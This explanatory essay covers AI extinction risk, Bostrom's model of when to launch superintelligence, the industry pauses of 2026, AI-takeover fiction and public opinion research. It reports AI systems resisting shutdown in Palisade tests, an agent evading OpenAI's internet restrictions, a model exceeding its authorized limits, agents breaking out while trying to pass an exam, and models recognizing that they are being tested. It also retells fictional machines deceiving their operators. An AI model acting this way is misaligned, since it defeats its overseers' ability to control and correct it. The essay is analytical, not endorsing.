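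Estimates of catastrophic risk tend to be higher when the definition of catastrophe includes smaller losses. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The paper's examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

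Some people who work on AI safety are more worried than the typical researcher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is a much stronger claim than a 10% answer in the survey, because it has a deadline and leaves out disempowerment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Nate Soares of MIRI told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he considers extinction the most likely outcome.

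The same article quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, who objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also trained as a microbiologist, doubts that an AI could easily make a virus that kills everyone. He compares it to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin it. His objection makes one route to extinction seem less likely but doesn't rule out others. Khlaaf is right that nobody can check these percentages against a record of past cases. But anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence has to assume some level of risk, and zero is no easier to check than any other figure.

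### How much risk a longer life would be worth

Bostrom, who did much to popularize the fear of superintelligence, now argues that even a large risk might be worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing it to having risky surgery rather than playing Russian roulette. A roulette player who puts down the gun is safe, but people who give up superintelligence will still die of something, as about 170,000 people do every day.

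In his simplest model, people either launch a superintelligence immediately or never build one. If they never build one, the average person has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of people that healthy die each year. If that rate never rose with age, they would live for another 1,400 years on average.

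Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be

(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40,

and the limit would drop to 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%. So even a modest medical success would justify a risk several times the median in the AI Impacts survey, provided that life expectancy is all that matters.

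### How long to wait

Even if launching advanced AI is better than never launching it, launching later, after more work on safety, may be better still. Suppose 1 person in 40 dies each year, the risk starts at 50%, and safety research cuts it by a tenth every year. The table shows one person's chance of living to see a successful launch.

| Years of waiting | Chance of being alive at the launch | Risk at the launch | Chance of living to see it succeed |
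|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 62% |
| 9 | 80% | 19% | 64% |
| 15 | 68% | 10% | 61% |
| 20 | 60% | 6% | 57% |
| 40 | 36% | 0.7% | 36% |

Waiting about nine years gives the best chance. To see why, compare what another year gains with what it costs. It lowers the risk by a tenth of *x*. But 1 person in 40 dies during the year, and that person loses something only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a chance of 1 − *x*. The two sides balance when

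0.1 × *x* = 0.025 × (1 − *x*),

or *x* = 20%. While the risk is higher than that, it pays to wait. Once it is lower, too many people die waiting.

Bostrom's full model also counts the years people live before the launch, which makes waiting slightly less costly. His formula for the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which it shrinks, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success. With the numbers above, it gives 9.4 years. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover many other cases, including these:

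| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Very fast and very slow progress on safety can both favour an early launch. If the risk halves every year, people soon have little left to gain by waiting. If it falls by only 1% a year, many of them will die before the launch becomes much safer. (One entry elsewhere in Bostrom's table looks like a slip. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, it gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

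Some of these results depend more on the model's assumptions than others. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay stays between about 7 and 11 years when Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3% a year, makes life after the launch twice as good, or lets extra years lose value. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting alone changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years, and also making life after the launch twice as good changes it back to launching at once. The model is therefore least reliable when safety research is slow, and nobody knows how fast that research will reduce the risk.

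Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Clark writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare trying to stop at the right moment to trying to catch a falling knife. Developers would have to recognize that moment, and then stop just when the system was most valuable and their rivals were close behind. They would also need accurate test results, which are harder to get when a model can recognize that it is being tested. Bostrom accepts that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

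### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that this is an odd omission for a philosopher known for his concern about the distant future. In the first table, waiting 20 years instead of nine lowers a living person's chance of seeing a success from 64% to 57%, but it also cuts the risk of extinction from 19% to 6%. Someone who cares even moderately about future generations might prefer the longer wait.

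If only humanity's survival counted, the cost of waiting would no longer be that individuals die. It would be the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes everyone out first. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000 each year. The balance is then

0.1 × *x* = 0.001 × (1 − *x*),

so people should wait until the risk is about 1%. Starting from 50%, this would take about 37 years.

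Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work. He has told critics that he wouldn't defend the narrower view as correct all things considered, and he treats it as one part of a fuller moral view. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

Concern for future generations can also favour speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress in general can lower the overall risk of existential catastrophe. A society that advances faster gets through each dangerous stage more quickly and sooner becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety. They make an exception for cases where the speed itself adds to the danger. A race to build superintelligence could easily be such a case, since companies that hurry have less time to test their systems.

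The comparison with surgery also raises the matter of consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be putting everyone at risk. Haggstrom thinks that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so he wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom does discuss how people's interests differ, arguing that those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch because they have less to lose. Haggstrom was 58 when he wrote his reply, so by this argument he would have more reason than most to hurry, yet he finds the idea abhorrent. A dying patient might equally resent a majority that voted to wait. A vote would still show how many people want to take the gamble, which can't be worked out from death rates.

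Longer lives might also come without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine raised the 40 remaining years to 700, the 97% limit would fall to 50%. In the simplified model, halving the death rate to 1 in 80 would also make it best to wait about 14 years, until the risk was 11%. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years. But he thinks AI systems slightly less capable than AGI are unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people. This is a fair answer for the next few years, but his longer delays depend on how likely anti-ageing treatments are over several decades, which he doesn't estimate.

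Most importantly, a gain in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so the simple model would favour using the machine, but nearly everyone would call it mass murder. Bostrom has replied that his limit marks where life expectancy rises, not what risk people should accept, and that there may be moral reasons to treat killing by lottery differently from letting technology advance. The paper itself states that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

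The average also doesn't show who gains. If only one person in ten could get the treatment, average life expectancy after a success would still be 176 years, and the limit on risk would be 77%. The other nine would then accept up to a 77% chance of death for no benefit.

Few people value every extra year equally, though the simple model assumes they do. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot. He therefore adds a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, using a value from research on health economics. In this version, a life twice as long is worth only 1.67 times as much, so people refuse the coin toss. But a life 35 times as long is still worth about 14 times as much, which lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Haggstrom guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk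 of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, the model is a poor guide to what people want.

### When more goods stop being worth the risk

Bostrom's results depend mostly on longer life, but the optimists also promise material abundance. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom notes that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

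Suppose AI makes people 10% richer each year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that life at today's standard of living has a value of 6, on a scale where making people 10% richer today adds 0.1.

Suppose first that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. Each year with the AI then adds 0.1 to the value of life, but it also carries a 1% risk of extinction. The expected loss from that risk is 1% of the value of life, or 0.06 in the first year. People should continue until life is worth 10, when the expected loss also reaches 0.1. This takes 40 years, because the value of life starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 a year. By then people would be about 50 times as rich, but they would have taken a 33% risk of extinction.

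Now suppose each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so the first adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on. The risk then starts to outweigh the gain after about four and a half years, when people are about 57% richer and have taken a total risk of about 4%. The additions never total more than 1, however many times consumption doubles, so life can't be worth more than 7. Even if the AI could deliver unlimited goods overnight, people shouldn't accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get them.

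Both assumptions are within the range economists commonly use, yet one justifies nearly eight times as much risk as the other. Reliable food and electricity help people who lack them far more than a third washing machine helps a family that already has two. People in poor countries could therefore reasonably accept more risk for cheap goods than people in rich ones.

According to Bostrom, Jones finds that people should tolerate a much larger total risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra goods, since a healthy 90-year-old can enjoy breakfast as much as a 40-year-old. For people who already live comfortably, the case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on the penthouses Musk promises.

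### What companies and governments chose in 2026

Haggstrom feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead. But in September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr reports that Altman had also told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down. According to the news agency ANI, Altman then promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

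The companies had already paused some work on their own after the summer's incidents. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

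These pauses were very short by the standards of Bostrom's model. If safety research lowers a 50% risk by a tenth each year, a two-week pause lowers it only to 49.8%. A pause to fix a known fault can do far more good than that, because engineers may repair in days a problem that would otherwise have caused trouble for months. But such a pause gives wider safety research more time only if the company also delays its next, more capable system.

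Bostrom rather likes pauses in which the leading company uses up some of its lead. They need no new regulator, and they end by themselves when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead, so a company acting alone can't wait nine years. A longer delay would need governments, and he lists many ways in which that could go wrong:

- Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects.
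- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress came in a dangerous burst afterwards.
- Enforcement could require a powerful surveillance system.
- A temporary ban could become permanent, and people would lose the benefits for good.

These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but a race raises most of the same problems. For example, secret military projects are also likely when countries compete to be first. Bostrom thinks a limited agreement might work if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced. Both countries would stop their large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

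The US government chose not to slow AI development. In late September, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, according to the Associated Press, vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, but they did not agree to stop any training.

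Companies kept releasing stronger models in October and November. On 7 November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only 34% had thought slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and another 34% had preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so researchers may have changed their minds less than these figures suggest.

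## What The Terminator and other stories say

The best-known story about AI destroying humanity is *The Terminator* (1984), which James Cameron directed and co-wrote. The US military has handed its defences to Skynet, a computer network built by Cyberdyne. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that Skynet saw all humans as a threat, not only those on the enemy's side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. It started a nuclear war and then built robots to hunt the survivors. By 2029 the survivors are winning, so Skynet sends a Terminator, a robot with living skin, back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to their leader.

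*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains why Skynet thought people were a threat, which Reese doesn't. Cyberdyne's computers fly the Air Force's stealth bombers perfectly without crews, so Congress pays for Skynet. The system goes online on 4 August 1997, takes over strategic defence, learns quickly and becomes aware of itself 25 days later. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian reply will kill its enemies in America, and three billion people die.

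Nobody in this story does anything obviously stupid until the panic. The bombers' perfect record seemed a good reason to trust the same company's computers with more responsibility, though flying a bomber well shows little about what a system will do when somebody tries to turn it off.

### Earlier stories of machines taking over

The idea that machines might take over is much older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving faster than animals and would one day be to people what people are to horses and dogs. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, but he still called for "war to the death" against every machine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country bans machinery. The computer pioneer Alan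 Turing cited the book in 1951 when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) removes the need that Butler relied on. It introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour, though its robots are made of artificial flesh. The factory's manager promises that within ten years robots will make so much wheat and cloth that goods will cost almost nothing and nobody will have to work. Musk made much the same promise in 2026, also with a ten-year deadline.

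In the play, people stop working and stop having children, and governments use robots as soldiers. Then the robots revolt. One of their leaders complains that robots can do everything, while people only give orders. The robots kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Of these stories, this one comes closest to showing machines deciding that humans are unnecessary. The robots turn out to be wrong, because nobody left alive knows how to make more of them and the existing ones are wearing out.

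D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, is closer to what researchers now worry about. The United States puts a computer, Colossus, in charge of its nuclear missiles to keep the peace. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world, because that is an effective way to prevent war. In the film, it offers people "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It does this without hating anyone, because its makers gave it a goal and far too much power to pursue it.

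In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL 9000, the computer that runs their spaceship. HAL reads their lips, concludes that the crew would endanger the mission, and kills most of them. The director, Stanley Kubrick, got expert advice from I. J. Good.

In *The Matrix* (1999), unusually, the machines keep people because they need them. Humans have blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines farm human bodies for electricity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, objects that a body generates only as much electricity as a potato. A more basic problem is that a person gives off about 100 watts, mostly as heat, and has to eat food containing at least as much energy. The machines would do better to burn the food, so electricity is an even weaker reason for them to keep people than labour is.

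### Stories in which the machines are kind

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when four great computers, the Machines, manage the world economy. The world's leader notices small errors in their work, each of which harms someone who opposes the Machines. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's robots can't let a human being come to harm, and the Machines have extended this rule to humanity as a whole. They believe people would suffer without them, so they damage their opponents' careers and keep it secret to avoid resistance.

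Calvin suggests that this may be for the best, because humanity never really controlled its own future and now has peace and enough of everything. But a developer in 2026 who caught an AI system deceiving its operators and sidelining its critics would report a serious loss of control. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows how kindness can go wrong even when robots don't deceive people about their goal. Its robots must guard people from harm, so they forbid anything even slightly risky and medicate anyone who is unhappy about it.

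*Star Trek* depicts an age of plenty in which people remain in control. By the 24th century, machines called replicators make food and objects on demand, and people on Earth have given up money. People still command the starships, and the ship's computer generally does what they ask. The stories mostly don't explain how people get positional goods, which replicators can't make more of. For example, Captain Picard's family has a vineyard in France, but it isn't clear how anyone else would get one.

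Several technology leaders prefer Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012. Musk named two of SpaceX's landing ships after spaceships in *The Player of Games*. Zuckerberg picked the same novel for his book club in 2015, and Amodei discusses it in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the Culture, superintelligent machines called Minds run nearly everything, and people live for centuries, own whatever they like and work only if they want to.

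The Minds don't need people but are fond of them. Banks therefore takes for granted that somebody managed to build superintelligent machines that care about humans, which is what pessimists doubt. He also presents the opposing view. The main character of *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel, fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks its machines have taken charge of its people.

### Skynet and the research argument

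Skynet resembles the machines in the research argument in some ways but not in others.

| | The first two *Terminator* films | The research argument |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat, and strikes when they try to switch it off | A system pursues some other goal, and people are in the way |
| Awareness | The danger begins when Skynet becomes self-aware | A system has to understand its situation but needn't be conscious |
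| Bodies | Armed robots, some of which can pass for people | Software may be enough to gain power, though machines need robots to do without people |
| Speed | War comes 25 days after Skynet goes online | Researchers disagree, and a system might behave well for years first |
| Fighting back | People win after more than 30 years of war | People's best chance is early, before the machines are much more capable |
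| Blame | The military, and an engineer who didn't foresee the result | Competition among many companies and governments |

Researchers who reject the comparison with The Terminator usually object to the machines' motive. Eden writes that serious accounts of the risk concern machines that are indifferent to people, and that a sudden outbreak of hostile machines is an "apocalyptic fantasy". The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to an engineer who doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric project.

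The first two films make this mistake less than Eden suggests. Reese warns Sarah that the Terminator feels no pity, remorse or fear, which sounds more like indifference than hatred. Skynet also has an understandable reason to attack, since people are about to switch it off. The larger difference from the research argument is that Skynet doesn't seem to want anything besides survival. In that argument, a machine resists shutdown so that it can pursue some other goal. Because the films leave out that goal, viewers may think survival was what the machine wanted all along.

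The moment of awakening is misleading too. Some models in Palisade Research's tests got around a shutdown with no sign of having awakened first.

*Terminator 2* also has a Terminator that the human resistance has captured and reprogrammed to protect Sarah's son, John. At the end, it asks to be destroyed in molten steel so that nobody can use its chip to build Skynet. It behaves better than many researchers hope AI will, but the film treats changing its goals as little more than a repair. Developers in 2026 have no comparably direct way to change a model's goals.

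The war is long largely because the plot needs it to be. Bostrom has called this a "good-story bias", since a film in which everyone suddenly died would be short and disappointing. Shooting people one by one is also an inefficient way to exterminate them. Skynet's early attack looks unwise too, because a nuclear war would wreck the power stations and factories it depended on. But it faced being switched off and had little time to prepare anything better.

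The robots' disguises resemble today's AI more than their guns do. In the first film, the Terminator imitates the voice of Sarah's mother on the telephone to find out where Sarah is hiding. Ordinary software can now copy a voice, and the agent in AISI's worst case needed only a few fake accounts to pose as several people.

Who is to blame for the disaster changes over the course of the films. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah turns on Miles Dyson, the Cyberdyne engineer whose chip will lead to Skynet, and compares him to the men who built the hydrogen bomb. Roberts (2026) praises the scene in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*. Dyson then helps to blow up his own laboratory, and the disaster seems to have been averted. But in *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), a different military system called Legion destroys the world. This version is closer to the research argument that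 stopping one engineer or company achieves little if rivals carry on, although the producers needed a new enemy in any case.

Some critics of the films still take the risk seriously. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio complained that the films don't fit how researchers build AI systems, and he later became one of the best-known people warning about extinction. Hawking found the plot implausible but the danger real. Eden objects to the films partly because some sceptics refute a film's plot and believe they have answered the researchers. He exempts *2001* and *Ex Machina*, whose machines he considers subtler and more rational.

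Other people find fiction useful. The philosopher Huw Price has argued that the kind of imagination found in novels and films is important for understanding how varied the possible futures are. After the attack on Hugging Face, people began to call 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day", according to WTOP News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). The name fits the agents' breakout better than their motive, because they were trying to pass an exam, not to defend themselves as Skynet does.

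### Automated weapons and Cameron's warnings

The films' most practical warning is about giving machines control of weapons. In 2016 Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", in which machines could make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. WTOP News describes Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that its analysts check the targets independently. This makes Lavender different from Skynet only if the analysts have enough time to check and are willing to disagree with the system.

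Shapshak (2026) recounts in *Should AI be able to give a kill order?* that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei objected to the weapons because he thought the systems weren't reliable enough, not because he feared they would rebel. An automated weapon can kill the wrong people by mistake while carrying out its orders.

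Cameron is worried about weapons too. The A.V. Club reported that in August 2025 he told Rolling Stone there was still a danger of "a Terminator-style apocalypse" if militaries combined AI with their weapons, including nuclear ones. According to The Daily Beast's *James Cameron Says AI May Cause ‘Terminator-Style’ Nuclear Apocalypse*, he thought warfare was becoming so fast that only a superintelligence could keep up. He hoped people would keep a human in the loop, but added that human mistakes had already brought the world close to nuclear war.

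Machines have made such mistakes too. In September 1983, a year before *The Terminator* came out, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. A faster computer relying on the same satellite data would have made the same mistake sooner.

Later in 2025, Cameron told the Australian programme 7.30 that society wasn't doing enough to "put the brakes on" superintelligence, and blamed rich people racing to get richer. Ferguson and Freri's *James Cameron opens up on AI* also reports that he had used no generative AI in his *Avatar* films. But he sits on the board of the AI company Stability AI and has been learning to use the kind of tools it makes. According to ITC.ua, in the Rolling Stone interview he listed superintelligence, nuclear weapons and environmental damage as three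 threats to human existence, then wondered whether superintelligence might also be the answer.

James Cameron's difficulties with a new *Terminator* script have made him more cautious about predicting the future. In an interview reported in TechNode's *卡梅隆全身心回归《终结者 7》* (February 2026), he said that technology had caught up with science fiction and that he could no longer see ahead as he had in 1984. He doubted that anyone knew what the world would look like in a year or two.

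Some of the warnings that circulated under James Cameron's name in 2026 were older. BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* dates his line "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen" to July 2023 and describes it as a joke. WTOP News doubts that he meant *The Terminator* as a warning. By the usual account, he got the idea for the film from a fever dream.

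## What fiction does to public views

Many people think the public fears AI because of films like *The Terminator*. Some scholars agree, including Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2025), who reviewed earlier research in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*. But people might also fear AI because it could take their job or because they have read about it in the news, and films may do little more than shape how they picture it.

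### What people are afraid of

Pew, Ipsos, Gallup and YouGov have all polled Americans about AI, but they asked about different fears.

| Poll | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | Are you concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently? | 71% concerned |
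| Gallup, May 2023 | Will AI increase or reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years? | 75% reduce |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, July 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war? | 70% agree |

More people seem to worry about jobs than about extinction. In the spring of 2023, three quarters of Americans told Gallup they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while fewer than half told YouGov they were even somewhat concerned that it would end the human race. The comparison is rough, since Gallup asked for a prediction and YouGov asked about a feeling. Still, if people got their fears mainly from *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, one would expect more of them to worry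 about extinction than about jobs.

The 70% in the last row comes from a different question than the earlier rows, so it doesn't show a sudden rise in the fear of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* explains that the July poll asked 1,001 voters whether they agreed with a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and company heads had signed. People can support preparing for a disaster without expecting it to happen, and they also tend to agree with statements in polls. Even so, when the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the same sentence to 273 students in 2024, only about 40% agreed.

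Another problem with polls on AI is that the meaning of the term varies and shifts, as GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* notes. One person may answer with a chatbot in mind and another with Skynet. All the polls in the table also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked real organizations, so people may be more worried now for reasons unrelated to films.

Open-ended survey questions give a better idea of what people have in mind. In July 2019, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. About 23% expressed worry. Some of them mentioned films, including an Australian who thought AI might be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)".

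Films could have influenced these people. When Kelley and colleagues asked where respondents had learned about AI, 40% mentioned films or TV shows, nearly as many as mentioned social media (45%) or television reports (42%). Only 13% mentioned using products with AI in them. The survey took place more than three years before ChatGPT came out, so the last figure would surely be higher today.

But worry varied between countries. It appeared in 31% of answers in France and 14% in South Korea, although cinemas in both countries show Hollywood films. In India it appeared in only 9%, though people there may have been more inclined to give a polite answer. If films were the main cause of worry, countries that watch many of the same films should have more similar levels of it.

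### How stories might shape beliefs

The usual explanation of how films could have such an effect is *cultivation theory*, which the communication scholar George Gerbner developed in the 1970s. According to this theory, people who repeatedly see the same kind of story come to believe that the real world resembles it. Gerbner studied television, where violent crime is far more common than in real life, and found that heavy viewers thought the world more dangerous than light viewers did. No single programme has to persuade anybody, but someone who has watched hundreds of courtroom dramas may have a clear idea of what happens in a courtroom without ever having been in one.

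Fiction seems likely to influence views of AI in this way, because until recently most people had encountered AI mainly in films and on television. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had not seen any of several films about AI, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

Researchers distinguish *first-order* cultivation, which changes what people think the facts are (such as how soon AGI will arrive), from *second-order* cultivation, which changes attitudes (such as whether the prospect frightens them). A film could lead a viewer to expect AGI in five years and look forward to it. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to AGI. Its subtitle refers to "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for news and entertainment, which is a good reason not to treat "the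 media" as a single influence.

Cultivation effects are usually small. In *Television, Continuity, and Change* (2021), Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined five decades of studies and found an average correlation of about 0.1 between viewing and beliefs. A correlation of 1 would mean that viewing predicted beliefs perfectly, and 0 that it didn't predict them at all. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in beliefs that goes with viewing, so here it is

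0.1² = 0.01, or 1%.

Even a small effect might matter in a country where nearly everyone watches television, but other factors account for 99% of the differences between people.

It also isn't obvious whether science fiction should make people more fearful of AI or more favorable to it. The genre includes Skynet, but also R2-D2 and the obedient computers of *Star Trek*. Even frightening stories can make a technology attractive. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality, helped create enthusiasm for the technology.

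### What surveys of viewers found

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) drew on focus groups and an online survey of 1,222 Americans. Most respondents were optimistic about AI's future. Most also thought it could replace human jobs, but few thought it could feel emotion. Respondents' beliefs about AI in entertainment were associated with their beliefs about AI in reality. Those who thought films and TV shows depicted AI realistically were more likely to picture it as a romantic partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a rival for jobs or a surveillance tool.

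This finding fits cultivation theory, but the same result could appear even if films had no influence. Someone who already expects robots to rise up will naturally find *The Terminator* more realistic than someone who doesn't. The finding is also about how realistic people think the films are, not how many they have seen.

A national online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 measured how often people watched science fiction and how much they supported two technologies that don't exist yet: copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for copying minds rose by 0.31 points with each step up a four-level scale of viewing. The most frequent viewers were about 0.9 points more supportive than the least frequent, after allowing for age, sex, education, religion and several other differences. For making planets habitable, the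 increase was about half as large. Following news about science and technology was associated with even more support for both.

Neither technology is quite the same as AI. But although minds trapped in computers are a staple of horror stories such as *Black Mirror*, people who watched more science fiction liked the idea better. Some earlier surveys have also linked science fiction viewing to support for AI. *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,206 American adults by Choi, Lee and colleagues, found that those who had seen more about AI in the media supported it more strongly. The link was strongest among people who felt angrier and less hopeful about AI.

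### Why a correlation can't settle the matter

None of these surveys can show that films change how much people fear AI. People choose what they watch, and whatever leads them to a film may also affect what they think of AI. *Black Mirror*, for example, may attract people who worry about technology because it takes their worry seriously, and people who love technology because they enjoy the gadgets.

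A made-up example shows how misleading the numbers can be. Suppose that films have no effect on anyone, and that 20% of programmers fear AI and 50% of other people do, whatever they watch. Suppose also that 60 out of 100 science fiction fans are programmers, but only 10 out of 100 other people are. The number who fear AI is then

- among 100 fans: 60 × 20% + 40 × 50% = 32
- among 100 other people: 10 × 20% + 90 × 50% = 47

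If programmers watched more science fiction than other people and were less afraid of AI, fans would look much calmer than non-fans even if the films had no effect. If programmers were more afraid, the same films would seem to cause fear. Researchers can compare programmers with programmers, but only if they asked about people's jobs, and there will always be differences they didn't ask about.

Films can't easily explain why concern about AI rose when it did. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed close to that level. Hollywood had been making films about murderous machines for decades, and no new film released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys could plausibly have caused the jump. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and news coverage of AI suddenly increased.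 Films may have influenced how people reacted to ChatGPT, since someone who had seen *The Terminator* had a frightening comparison ready.

### Testing the phrase "killer robots"

An experiment can get around the problem that people choose what they watch, because the researcher randomly assigns each person a version of a question. The campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons, which choose their targets without a person's approval, provided a good opportunity for such an experiment. The campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", and critics accused them of using science fiction to scare the public.

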